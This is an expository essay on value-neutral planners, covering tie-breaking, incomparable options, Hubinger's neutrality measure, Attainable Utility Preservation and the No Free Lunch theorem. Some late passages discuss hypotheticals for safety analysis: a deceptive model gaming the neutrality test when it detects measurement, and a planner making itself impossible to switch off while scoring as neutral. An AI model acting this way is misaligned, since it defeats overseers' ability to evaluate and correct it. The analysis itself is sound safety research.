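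*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) sets out the proof, part of which closely resembles the argument about plans 1 and 2. Suppose the votes split equally between candidates x and y, and the rule names x. If every voter changes sides, neutrality requires the rule to name y. But each candidate still has the same number of votes, so anonymity requires the rule to name x again. The rule must therefore report a tie.

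When a rule has to name a single winner every time, whether it can treat everyone alike depends on arithmetic. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, cite a 1983 theorem by Hervé Moulin about h voters who each rank n candidates without ties. A rule that always names one winner can be anonymous, neutral and efficient exactly when

gcd(h, n!) = 1,

which means that no whole number from 2 to n divides h. "Efficient" means that the rule never picks a candidate whom all the voters rank below some particular rival. With three candidates, such a rule exists for five or seven voters but not for four or nine. It doesn't exist for three voters either. If their rankings are abc, bca and cab, moving each candidate one place round the cycle produces the same three ballots, so a rule that picks a would also have to pick b.

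A planner can be treated as an election with one voter, whose ranking of plans comes from the planner's objective. With one voter (h = 1), the arithmetic condition in Moulin's theorem is no obstacle, because the rule can pick that voter's favourite. But the theorem assumes strict rankings, and an objective can have several plans tied for first. Efficiency, like exact optimality, prevents a rule from avoiding such a tie by choosing a worse plan.

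Bubboloni and Gori describe two standard ways to break ties. One uses a predetermined ranking of the candidates, which is not neutral, and the other uses the preferences of one chosen voter, which is not anonymous. The lowest-number maximiser uses the first method. Bubboloni and Gori also study weaker conditions, which require a rule to treat candidates alike only within specified classes. If the classes for the lorry were "buys from X" and "buys from Y", the X-favouring maximiser would meet such a condition, because the condition would never compare an X plan with a Y plan.

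### The only planner that is exactly optimal and symmetric

Let B be the set of best plans under an objective U. Exact optimality gives every plan outside B a probability of 0. Exchanging any two plans in B leaves the objective unchanged, so symmetry gives them equal chances. The chances add up to 1, so for every plan a in B,

F(a | U) = 1 / |B|,

where |B| is the number of plans in B. This is the uniform maximiser. Since it satisfies both conditions, it is the only planner that does.

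The proof uses only exchanges between plans that tie for best, so for an exactly optimal planner, symmetry adds only the requirement that it choose each of them with equal probability. Exact optimality already guarantees the other requirements of full symmetry, such as finding the shortest 25-stop tour as reliably as leaving the lorry in the yard.

The result also assumes that the number of best plans is finite. Suppose each order has a reference number, which can be any whole number, and the objective doesn't depend on it. Infinitely many plans then tie. If each had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1, and if each had probability 0, the total would be 0, so no planner can satisfy both conditions.

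### Splitting a plan in two

The uniform maximiser gives each tied plan an equal chance, so the chance of buying from a given supplier depends on how the plans are listed. Suppose Ann normally drives the lorry, but Bob can take over on the north road to supplier X. Someone splits plan 1 into plan 1a, in which Ann drives, and plan 1b, in which Bob drives. Three plans now tie under "time", each with a chance of 1/3, and the chance of buying from X rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With nine possible drivers for plan 1, it would be 9/10. The chance changes even though suppliers are still not part of the objective and the planner's rule is the same.

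Even adding a plan that combines two others can have this effect. Suppose we add "roll a die, take plan 2 on a six and plan 1 otherwise" to the original list. The new plan ties with plans 1 and 2, so the total chance of carrying out plan 1 is 1/3 + 1/3 × 5/6 = 11/18, or about 0.61.

No other way of dividing the probability meets both conditions and removes the effect of splitting plan 1 into 1a and 1b. To keep the suppliers' chances equal, plans 1a and 1b would have to share a probability of 1/2 while plan 2 kept the other half. But symmetry requires each of the three plans to have a probability of 1/3.

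### Choice under ignorance

A similar problem arises in choices under ignorance, in which a decision-maker knows which states of the world are possible but has no probabilities for them. The Laplace Rule gives every state the same probability and then maximises expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two options and two states. The first option is worth 8 in one state and 2 in the other, and the second is worth 1 and 7. Their expected utilities are 5 and 4, so the first is better. But if we split the second state into two copies, each of the three states has a probability of 1/3. The expected utilities become 4 and 5, so the second is better.

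The *symmetry* axiom requires that relabelling the states not change which decisions are best. The *deletion of repetitious states* axiom requires that, if every decision has the same outcome in two states, dropping one of them not change which decisions are best. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states both formally and argues that the second captures complete ignorance better than any other axiom on his list. Both axioms also appear in Milnor's *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954, and in Arrow and Hurwicz's *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972). According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz published his own first version in 1951, with axioms he credited to Herman Chernoff.

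Arrow and Hurwicz proved that the two axioms, combined with some weak consistency and dominance conditions, imply that a choice can depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each option. This is a serious drawback, because an option worth 10 in 999 states and 0 in one state then counts as no better than an option worth 0 in 999 states and 10 in one.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) nevertheless treats duplicate states as a convincing reason to reject the Laplace Rule. In its example, learning that there is no life on Mars changes an investment decision. Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much, because it would rule out every plausible rival as well. His proof uses three options, with S2a and S2b as two copies of one state:

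| | S1 | S2a | S2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, option 1 is worth 2 in S1 and 1 in S2, and option 2 is worth 1 in S1 and 2 in S2, so they are equally good by symmetry. If splitting a state makes no difference, they remain equally good after the split shown in the table. Options 2 and 3 are also equally good by symmetry, because exchanging S1 and S2b turns one into the other. Options 1 and 3 must then be equally good, provided that equality is transitive and does not depend on which other options are available. But option 3 is better than option 1 in S2a and no worse in the other states.

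These axioms concern copies of states, while splitting plan 1 copies an option, so the theorems do not apply directly to the uniform maximiser. It ranks plans 1a, 1b and 2 as equally good after the split, just as it ranked plans 1 and 2 before, and only the chances of choosing them change. In both problems, though, treating the items on a list equally makes the result depend on how someone divided up the possibilities.

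### Remedies for duplicated plans

The next table shows what several rules for breaking ties do under "time" once somebody has split plan 1.

| Rule | Chance of buying from X | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for plans | 2/3 | the list of plans |
| Equal chances for outcomes | 1/2 or 2/3 | the description of outcomes |
| Merge plans that "time" scores equally | not determined | a way to choose within the merged group |
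| Merge plans that all six objectives score equally | 1/2 | the set of objectives |
| Return all the best plans | not determined | someone to choose |
| Ask the user | depends on the user | the user's time |

The planner could count outcomes by picking one of the best outcomes at random and then picking a plan that leads to it. If an outcome records only the road and the supplier, X's chance returns to 1/2. If it also records who drove, the chance is 2/3 again. Counting outcomes causes a further problem if the planner uses it to fill in missing probabilities. Gustafsson considers a rule that gives equal probability to each distinct outcome an option might have. Options 1 and 3 in his table can each lead to outcomes worth 1 or 2, so both would score 1.5, although option 3 is never worse than option 1 and sometimes better.

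Merging equivalent plans requires a test of equivalence. Gustafsson suggests treating two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. For plans, indifference under the current objective is too broad a test. The objective "Time" ranks the suppliers equally, as well as the drivers, so plans 1a, 1b and 2 form a single group, and the planner still has to choose within it.

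A more promising test merges two plans only if every objective in some set scores them equally. None of the six objectives mentions the driver, so 1a and 1b merge, but the objective "X" separates them from plan 2. Plans 1a and 1b then have a chance of 1/4 each and plan 2 has 1/2, although all three are equally good, so the planner no longer satisfies symmetry over the full list. The result also depends on the set of objectives. Adding "Ann drives" separates 1a from 1b and raises X's chance to 2/3. If we allow every conceivable objective, no two plans merge. Gustafsson acknowledges the same difficulty with merging states, since for almost any way of splitting a state, some possible act would have different outcomes in the two parts.

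By treating suppliers as different and drivers as interchangeable, whoever chooses the set of objectives decides that an even split between suppliers matters more than an even split between drivers, even if they don't favour any supplier. This mild preference is not part of "time".

Returning the whole set of best plans avoids both the impossibility result and the problem of copies. With copies, the set {1, 2} becomes {1a, 1b, 2}, but neither set specifies how often to use each supplier. This approach is also deterministic and symmetric, because permuting the utilities permutes the set in the same way. Feys proves a related result for rankings. If a rule may report which contestants are "still tied", exactly one rule keeps contestants tied whenever a symmetry of the data exchanges them and separates them otherwise. Any strict ranking that keeps each tied group together then consists of this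 report plus an arbitrary order.

The lorry can follow only one plan, so a person or another program has to choose from the set. If that program always takes the first item, as some language-model agents do with interchangeable tools, the order of the list determines which supplier is used. The set can also be too large to print, since 20 minor details can give a plan over a million versions. A useful answer would then have to describe the set, for example as "north road, either supplier".

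Asking the user to choose brings in a preference, but the user is entitled to have one and can then add it to the objective. Asking takes time, and the planner still has to decide which details to ask about and how to present them. A planner that asked about the supplier but chose the driver itself would be sorting features into important and unimportant ones, as in merging. A user in a hurry might also accept whichever option came first.

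For many routine ties, a practical compromise is to have the operator list which features should be split evenly and have the planner randomise over those. The list still reflects a preference, but other people can read it and object.

### Plans that the objective does not rank

A utility function either ranks one plan above another or scores them equally, but some people's aims do not settle every comparison in this way. Suppose the firm cares about both time and safety, and the north road is quicker but the south road is safer. If the firm has no fixed rate for trading minutes against accidents, it may rank neither road above the other without regarding them as equal. Philosophers call such options incomparable or incommensurable.

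Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains the small-improvement test, the standard way to check whether two plans are equally good when neither is ranked above the other. Suppose a firm ranks neither its north plan nor its south plan above the other, and the north plan is then made slightly quicker. The quicker version is better than the original, so if the two original plans were equally good, it would also be better than the south plan. If the firm still ranks neither above the other, the original plans were not equally good.

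Suppose north scores 1 for time and 0 for safety, and south scores 0 for time and 1 for safety. The firm accepts any weight on time from 0.4 to 0.6, puts the remaining weight on safety, and ranks one plan above another only if the first scores higher under every accepted weighting.

| Weight on time | North | Improved north (1.1 for time) | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
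| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

If the firm accepted only the weight 0.5, north and south would tie, and the improvement would put north ahead. Because the firm accepts a range of weights, the improvement doesn't determine which of the two is better.

The argument for giving tied plans equal chances was that swapping them leaves the objective unchanged. Swapping the scores of north and south does change it, because the south road would then be the quicker one. Symmetry requires only that the plans' chances swap along with their scores. A planner that always takes the quicker plan meets this requirement and never picks a plan that the firm ranks below another, even though it is deterministic here and puts time ahead of safety. So for incomplete objectives, symmetry and a rule against choosing inferior plans no longer single out one planner or require a coin toss.

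Tossing a coin can also leave the planner with a worse plan here. Suppose the firm has booked the improved north plan. It is then offered a switch to the south plan, and later a switch from the south plan to the original north plan. A planner that tosses a fair coin whenever neither plan ranks higher has a 1/4 chance of accepting both offers and ending up with the original north plan, which is worse than the improved one. This could not happen if each switch were between equally good plans, because the last plan would then be as good as the first.

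A coin toss can still be acceptable for some incomparable options. Wang considers an arbitrary pick entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. He thinks it often seems unfitting in weightier cases, such as that of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. An arbitrary pick between incomparable options has to be justified by something like low stakes or the user's consent, because symmetry does not justify it.

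### AI agents and hard choices

In work presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise incomparable options. Many of these agents combine several aims into a weighted sum, which always ranks one option above the other or scores them as equal. For example, the planning software in a self-driving car typically scores each path on safety, comfort and progress, using weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. In the lorry example, any single weight on time would hide the fact that the firm has no settled view of how much time matters.

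Other systems list the Pareto-optimal options, those that cannot do better on one aim without doing worse on another. Wang points out that this does not identify hard choices either, because the list can include options that are easy to choose between, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and options that are exactly equal. Wang describes a liver transplant study by Bertsimas and colleagues that used such a list only to narrow the options. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies, discarded those that were worse than another policy on every aim, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This resembles returning the whole set of best plans.

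Wang's argument is conceptual, and there is little evidence about language models. He notes that existing studies of the models' choices assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they could not have found incomparability. He also doubts that behaviour alone could reveal it. A model can fail to respond to a small improvement by mistake, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with slightly better ratings in the shopping experiments of Allouah and colleagues.

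As a possible solution, Wang suggests an agent with several reward models whose weights differ slightly. The agent chooses an option if every model favours it, treats the options as tied if every model scores them equally, and classifies the choice as hard if the models disagree. Wang does not test whether this would work in practice. Somebody would also have to set the range of weights. If the weights on time run from 0.4 to 0.6, every model prefers north to south only when north's time score exceeds 1.5. If they run from 0.45 to 0.55, the score need only exceed about 1.22. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could narrow the range, and the agent would then settle some choices that its users still found hard.

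Once an agent has identified a hard choice, Wang sees three ways to proceed: hand it to a person, pick arbitrarily, or let the agent resolve it. The philosopher Ruth Chang favours handing it to a person. Wang objects that this is not always feasible, since a car that returned control to its driver at every hard choice would be useless and dangerous. For Wang, resolving a choice means deliberating until one option becomes preferable, as Sartre's student might have done. He knows of no technique that lets AI agents revise their objectives as people do, and he leaves open whether anyone should develop one. An agent that resolved a hard choice this way would not be value-neutral, because it would be acting on a preference that was not in the objective it was given.

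## Benefiting every objective by the same amount

Equal benefit concerns how much each objective gains from the planner's choice, whereas exact optimality, invariance and symmetry restrict which plans it may choose. Suppose six firms, one for each objective in the four-plan example, use the same planner. If four of them gain much more from it than the other two, the planner has in effect favoured those four, however it breaks ties.

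Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, turned this idea into a number. Let Y be a set of objectives, and let f(y) be the policy that planner f returns for objective y. V_y(π) is the expected value of following policy π, by the standards of y, with later rewards counting for less. The no-op is the policy of doing nothing. Hubinger's measure is

neutrality(f, Y) = stdev{V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y in Y}.

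The difference inside the braces is what objective y gains from the planner. The standard deviation measures how widely the gains spread around their average. A score of 0 means every objective gains the same amount, so lower scores mean more neutrality, despite the measure's name.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Hubinger's motive came partly from an argument about who will control the future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that AI systems with unwanted goals hold 1% of the world's resources and people hold the other 99%. People could expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future if, for any strategy the AI systems could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources had an analogous strategy that gained them about as much. The people could then divide into 99 groups, each as well placed as the AI systems.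 Their influence would also have to be flexible, because people do not yet know what they will want to do with it.

The name comes from game theory. In a symmetric two-player game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, but the players cannot both win. The argument requires only that the same strategy be available to both players, not that either copies the other's moves.

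Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers AI alignment the most important. If every capable AI were trying to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who also wanted paperclips. Hubinger is concerned about a milder version, in which an AI tries to do whatever its owner asks but is far better at tasks where success is easy to measure. The head of a company who wants profits, a safe family and a decent world might give the AI more and more control because it is so good at making profits. The other two aims would then lose out, even though the AI never disobeyed.

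The uneven planner shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the six firms start with equal resources, and each firm's resources are multiplied every year by one plus its gain. The four firms that care only about the road or only about the supplier gain 1, so their resources double each year. The two that care about combinations gain 0.5, so their resources grow by half. After ten years, those two firms' joint share of all resources has fallen from 33% to less than 3%.

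In the discussion of his post, Hubinger acknowledged that he had been using "strategy-stealing" in two senses. The first is about all the agents in the world, and whether a given AI can match the strategies of the others. The second is about a single AI, and whether some values would do better than others if many copies of it served many different values. His measure covers only the second. He expects the two to coincide in practice, because he thinks developers will mostly copy existing systems and so the first very capable ones will be much alike. The two can still differ. If all six firms use the uniform maximiser, none gains on the others, but a seventh firm with a better planner could overtake them all.

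### Scores for the seven planners

Suppose leaving the lorry in the yard is worth 0 to every firm. Each firm's gain is then the utility it gets from the planner's choice.

| Planner | north | south | X | Y | plans 1 and 4 | plans 2 and 3 | Average gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform maximiser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X-favouring maximiser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
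| Near-maximiser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed planner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random planner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven planner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

For the uneven planner, four gains lie 1/6 above the average and two lie 1/3 below it. The average squared difference is (4 × 1/36 + 2 × 1/9) / 6 = 1/18, and its square root is about 0.24.

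Five planners get a perfect score of 0. The minimiser is one of them, because it gives every firm the same amount, which is nothing. The average gain would show this, but the measure discards the average. The X-favouring maximiser also scores 0, because its preference for X makes no objective worse off and the measure only detects losses.

A planner that favours one firm can still score 0 if every objective loses the same amount as a result. For example, a planner might toss a coin between plans 1 and 3, both of which buy from X, unless the objective is "X" or "Y", in which case it picks any plan at random. Every objective then gains exactly 0.5. The planner gets a perfect score even though it buys from X five times out of six and wastes half of what each firm could have had.

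Near-misses have little effect on the score. If we add the finer measure of time as a seventh objective, the near-maximiser gains 0.97 on it and 1 on the rest, for a score of about 0.01. A complete failure on one objective can also have little effect if there are many others. A planner that serves 999 objectives perfectly and fails the thousandth completely scores only 0.03, though the failure may matter a lot to anyone who holds the thousandth value. Reporting the gap between the largest and smallest gain, which is 1 in this case, alongside the standard deviation would reveal the failure.

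### Attainable Utility Preservation

Hubinger adapted his formula from Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues designed to limit an agent's side effects. An AUP agent pursues a main reward, which its designers may have specified badly, and pays a penalty whenever it changes how well it could achieve a range of other objectives. The penalty for taking action a in state x is

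impact(x, a, Y) = (1/C) × Σ |Q_y(x, a) − Q_y(x, no-op)|,

where the sum runs over the objectives in Y. Q_y(x, a) is the value, by the standards of y, of taking action a and then following the best possible policy for y. C is a scaling constant. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one natural choice for the scale, which is the size of the utilities that the agent could attain after the baseline action.

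Suppose the lorry is in the yard. If it waits a minute, it can still achieve 1 on any of the six objectives, so C = 6. If it drives onto the north road, "south" drops to 0, but it can still satisfy each of the other five through plan 1 or plan 2, so the penalty is 1/6. If it commits to the whole of plan 1, "south", "Y" and "plans 2 and 3" all drop to 0, so the penalty is 1/2. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to keep its options open.

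In AUP, the no-op lasts a minute and is worth 1 under every objective, because the agent can follow the best policy for that objective afterwards. In Hubinger's measure, the no-op lasts for the whole period, so the part never arrives and the no-op is worth 0.

AUP also measures how a single action affects many objectives that the agent is not pursuing, whereas Hubinger's measure depends on how well the planner does when it is given each objective to pursue. A reader of Hubinger's post described a maze with two one-way doors and half of the possible destinations behind each. Going through either door helps half the objectives and rules out the rest, so AUP penalises both. But a planner that picks the correct door for each destination can achieve every objective, and its neutrality score can be 0. The fixed planner scores badly because it goes through the same door every time.

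The same reader noted that avoiding deactivation would create little spread because it helps almost every goal. A planner that made itself impossible to switch off and then gave each objective the same enormous gain would have a perfect neutrality score. Equal benefit therefore gives no protection against drastic plans, whereas AUP would penalise this one heavily.

AUP takes the absolute value of each change, so it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* says this helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Hubinger's first version of the neutrality measure also used the absolute value, but he removed it after Turner queried it. It had to be removed because it hides whether an objective gained or lost. Suppose that if the firm does nothing, a courier company picks one of the four plans at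 random. Doing nothing is then worth 0.5 to every objective, and the fixed planner gains 0.5 on three objectives and loses 0.5 on the other three. With absolute values, all six changes are 0.5 and the fixed planner appears perfectly neutral, whereas it scores 0.5 when the signs are kept.

The two formulas also differ in how much depends on the choice of objectives. In the paper that introduced AUP, which Turner reprints in his thesis, agents behaved conservatively and effectively even when the auxiliary objectives were randomly generated. Random objectives are good enough for detecting that something has changed, but much less useful for showing that a planner serves human values evenly, because a planner could treat random objectives alike and still be poor at everything that people find hard to measure. Hubinger lists as future work the problem of ensuring that the set Y contains all the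 values that people care about. An overseer also has to estimate V_y over the situations the system will meet after deployment, which nobody can sample in advance.

Another objection is that a deceptive model that understood the test could minimise its score whenever it detected that someone was calculating it. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the algorithm a model runs internally, not to its outputs. He conceded that a model that looks beyond its present task could still deceive the overseer in this way, so the overseer would also need some guarantee that the model considers only that task.

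### Which objectives, and compared with what?

The scores depend on the set of objectives, the no-op, and the most each objective could gain. The next table varies one of these at a time. Its last column adds a seventh objective that nothing can advance.

| Planner | Six objectives, no-op worth 0 | Only "north", "X" and "plans 1 and 4" | Plan 4 as the no-op | Seventh objective added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
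| Uniform maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| X-favouring maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Near-maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Fixed planner | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Random planner | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uneven planner | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

If Y contains only "north", "X" and "plans 1 and 4", the fixed planner scores 0, because plan 1 happens to satisfy all three. A tester who took Y from the firm's past customers could easily end up with a set like this, since customers who disliked plan 1 would have gone to another firm.

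Repeating objectives changes the scores, just as duplicating plans does, so the scores depend on how someone drew up the list. If Y contains ten slightly different versions of each objective about only the road or only the supplier, but one version of each objective that combines the two, the uneven planner's score falls from 0.24 to 0.11.

In the third column, a standing order sends the lorry south to supplier Y unless someone intervenes, so doing nothing means plan 4. That plan already fully satisfies "South", "Y" and "plans 1 and 4", while the other three objectives can gain 1. The uniform maximiser gives all six firms their best outcome and scores 0.5. A planner can score 0 only if it leaves every firm no better off than before, for instance by always returning plan 4. With this baseline, a planner therefore gets a better score by never helping any firm.

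The seventh objective comes from a comment on Hubinger's post. Effort advances some goals, such as making paperclips, but not others, such as building perpetual motion machines. If Y contains both kinds, any planner that is good at the achievable goals will produce unequal gains. Adding one unachievable objective raises the uniform maximiser's score to 0.35, almost as high as the uneven planner's 0.36. The random planner does better than either, and the minimiser stays at 0.

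The source of these problems becomes visible if we split each gain into two parts:

V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) = [best available value − V_y(no-op)] − regret.

The part in square brackets depends on the objective and the world. The planner controls only the regret. An exact maximiser has no regret, so its score measures only how unevenly the world distributes opportunities. One reader of the post was unsure whether value-neutral optimisation makes sense apart from an environment. That doubt is justified for this measure, because the same maximiser can score 0 in one world and 0.5 in another.

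### Putting gains on a common scale

The formula also requires utilities that can be compared between objectives. If the firm that wants supplier X writes its utilities as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, the uniform maximiser makes the same choices, but its score rises from 0 to 3.35. Hubinger therefore stipulates in a footnote that the values have comparable units. There are several ways to make the units comparable, and they give different results.

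The simplest method is to rescale each objective so that its worst plan is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. As with a percentage tolerance, the worst plan affects the result. Suppose driving into the river is again an option, and only the "north" firm minds, valuing it at −99. After rescaling, doing nothing is worth 0.99 to that firm and the north road is worth 1, so the firm gains only 0.01. The other five firms still gain 1 each, and the uniform maximiser scores 0.37.

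A second method rescales every objective to have the same standard deviation across the available plans. The six objectives each have a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it turns a gain of 1 into a gain of 2. An objective that only plan 1 satisfies has a standard deviation of 0.43, so its gain of 1 becomes 2.31. A planner that fully satisfies both kinds of objective therefore counts as benefiting the second kind more, whereas rescaling from worst to best would count the benefits as equal.

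A third method divides each gain by the largest gain that was possible:

(V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op)) / (best available value − V_y(no-op)).

Every exact maximiser then achieves 1 wherever the fraction is defined. But the denominator is 0 for the perpetual-motion objective and for any objective that the no-op already satisfies, so the tester has to leave those out. Small denominators also magnify small losses. Suppose that, under the finer measure of time, doing nothing is worth 0.96 because a neighbour will probably deliver the part. The near-maximiser raises this to 0.97 when it could have reached 1, so it achieves only a quarter of the possible gain. The magnification is useful here because it reveals a preference that was barely visible under the original measure.

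Whether the tester should leave out hopeless objectives depends on the purpose of the test. It makes sense to ignore gains that no planner could have provided when testing whether the planner is at fault. If the purpose is to find out whose values the resources will end up serving, the unscaled measure correctly shows that people who want perpetual motion machines fall behind when everybody gets a better planner.

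Hubinger later proposed comparing objectives by how hard the planner's result would be to match. The measure uses the largest fraction q at which a quantilizer with an agreed base distribution would do at least as well as the planner. The planner's optimisation power is −log₂ q bits, and the planner is neutral if this number varies little between objectives. If the four plans are equally likely, the uniform maximiser has a power of 1 bit on each of the six objectives, because half of the plans are best. The measure can compare an easy errand with a 25-stop tour because it depends on how few plans do as well. But the power is 2 bits on an objective that only plan 1 satisfies, and 0 on one that no plan can advance. The proposal therefore works best when few plans tie. It also needs a base distribution, which can itself introduce preferences.

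None of these methods measures how much one firm's satisfaction is worth in terms of another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's warning about comparing Alice's 10 with Bob's applies to all of them. Rescaling each objective from its worst outcome to its best gives the same range to a firm that mildly prefers blue lorries and a hospital waiting for a donor heart. Whoever chooses the scale decides how much each objective counts, and that choice can make the planner look fair or biased.

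The formula also does not match Hubinger's stated aim, which is a planner that leaves the existing distribution of resources or utility among the objectives unchanged. Equal gains do that only if every objective starts with the same amount. Suppose one firm starts with 90 units and another with 10, and the planner adds 100 to each. The score is 0, but the larger firm's share falls from 90% to 63%. To preserve the shares, the planner would have to add 180 and 20, for a score of 80. Comparing logarithms of the values would solve this, because equal differences in logarithms mean equal percentage growth, but it fails whenever doing nothing is worth 0, as in the original example.

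### No Free Lunch

So far, every planner that serves its objective has been able to read all four utilities. On large problems, a planner often has to examine plans one at a time, for example by simulating them, and has time for only a small fraction of them. A well-known theorem limits how evenly such a planner can serve different objectives.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the No Free Lunch theorem for optimisation in 1997. It covers search procedures that learn about a function only by evaluating it at one point after another, without repeating any. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all such procedures have the same average performance over all possible functions. This holds for any performance measure that depends only on the sequence of values found.

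In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley identified which smaller sets have the same property. If every function in the set is equally likely, the averages agree for all procedures exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in it among the points gives a function that is also in the set. The six objectives satisfy this condition because they include every way of giving 1 to two plans and 0 to the other two.

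*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why closure has this effect. Even if a searcher knows how many of the untested points have each value, every arrangement of those values among the points remains equally likely, so the results so far don't help it choose where to look next.

In the four-plan example, suppose a planner may inspect one plan's utility before it chooses. It knows that two plans are worth 1 and two are worth 0. Half the time, the inspected plan is worth 1 and the planner should take it. Otherwise two of the three remaining plans are worth 1, so a switch succeeds two times out of three. The best possible average is

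1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6.

The next table gives three procedures that reach it.

| Procedure | north | south | X | Y | plans 1 and 4 | plans 2 and 3 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect plan 1; if it is worth 0, take plan 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.37 |
| Inspect plan 1; if it is worth 0, take plan 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 0.37 |
| Inspect a random plan; if it is worth 0, take another at random | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0 |

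A procedure that follows a fixed order, keeps a good plan and switches from a bad one always fails exactly one objective. Its designer can choose which objective fails but cannot avoid the failure, and only randomising can spread it across objectives. More inspections would help. Igel and Toussaint give the average number a planner needs to find a best plan as (N + 1) / (n + 1), where N is the number of plans and n is the number of best plans. Here that is 5/3, whatever order the planner follows.

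The second procedure in the table shows how a planner can use prior knowledge of its customers' objectives. It suits a planner whose customers each care only about the road or only about the supplier. If plan 1 is worth 0 to such a customer, the objective must be "south" or "Y", and plan 4 satisfies both. The planner therefore serves all four ordinary objectives perfectly after a single inspection, but it fails "plans 2 and 3" completely. A planner that searched in random order would do better on that objective, which perhaps nobody has, but would give each ordinary customer only 5/6.

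Unequal demand has a similar effect. Igel and Toussaint prove that all procedures still have the same average only if any two functions that are permutations of each other are equally likely. Suppose half the requests are for "north" and a tenth are for each of the other five objectives. The procedure that fails "south" then succeeds in 90% of cases, and random order succeeds in 83%. A procedure that inspects plan 3 and falls back on plan 4 fails "north" and succeeds in only 50%. Knowing which requests to expect makes the planner more useful on average, but it also shows which users the planner can fail with the least effect on that average.

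Few real problems satisfy the theorem's conditions. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint count the sets of objectives that are closed under permutation. For four plans with utilities of 0 or 1, 31 of the 65,535 possible non-empty sets are closed. With eight plans, the fraction is below 10⁻⁷⁴. This count alone is weak evidence, because real classes of problems are not random draws from all possible sets. The paper's stronger argument is that in most applications some plans are neighbours, such as leaving at 9:00 and leaving at 9:01, and neighbouring plans have similar results. Shuffling the utilities would produce objectives that change sharply from one minute to the next. A set that excludes those objectives is not closed, so some procedures can do better on it than others.

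Researchers are still studying where the theorem stops applying. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) examines restricted classes of functions on problems small enough to analyse closely, and reports that some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others. The paper is about choosing an algorithm, but its results also matter for neutrality, because any advantage on a restricted class disappears when averaged over a closed class.

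The uniform maximiser gets 1 on all six objectives, although the set is closed, because it can read the whole objective. The theorem therefore does not show that knowledge as such is partial. Similarly, a map that shows which plans use the north road helps every customer who can say which road they want. A planner becomes partial when it has to guess part of the objective and relies on what most customers want. An overseer could reasonably ignore failures on objectives that no person would ever hold. But if a minority holds them, the planner's expectations disadvantage that minority as much as a built-in preference would.

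This suggests choosing Y to cover the values that people might want a planner to pursue, rather than every conceivable objective. On the four ordinary objectives, the planner that inspects plan 1 and falls back on plan 4 has a perfect average and a neutrality score of 0.

### Values that are harder to pursue

Some values people actually hold may still be at a disadvantage, partly because a planner learns less about how well it is serving them. Suppose a planner can inspect one plan when success is easy to measure, as with profit, but none when it is hard to measure, as with the good of a neighbourhood. In the four-plan example, the objectives that are easy to measure get 5/6 and the others get 1/2. If Y contains equal numbers of each, the score is 1/6. Hubinger's measure detects this problem if somebody can work out V_y for the values that are hard to measure.

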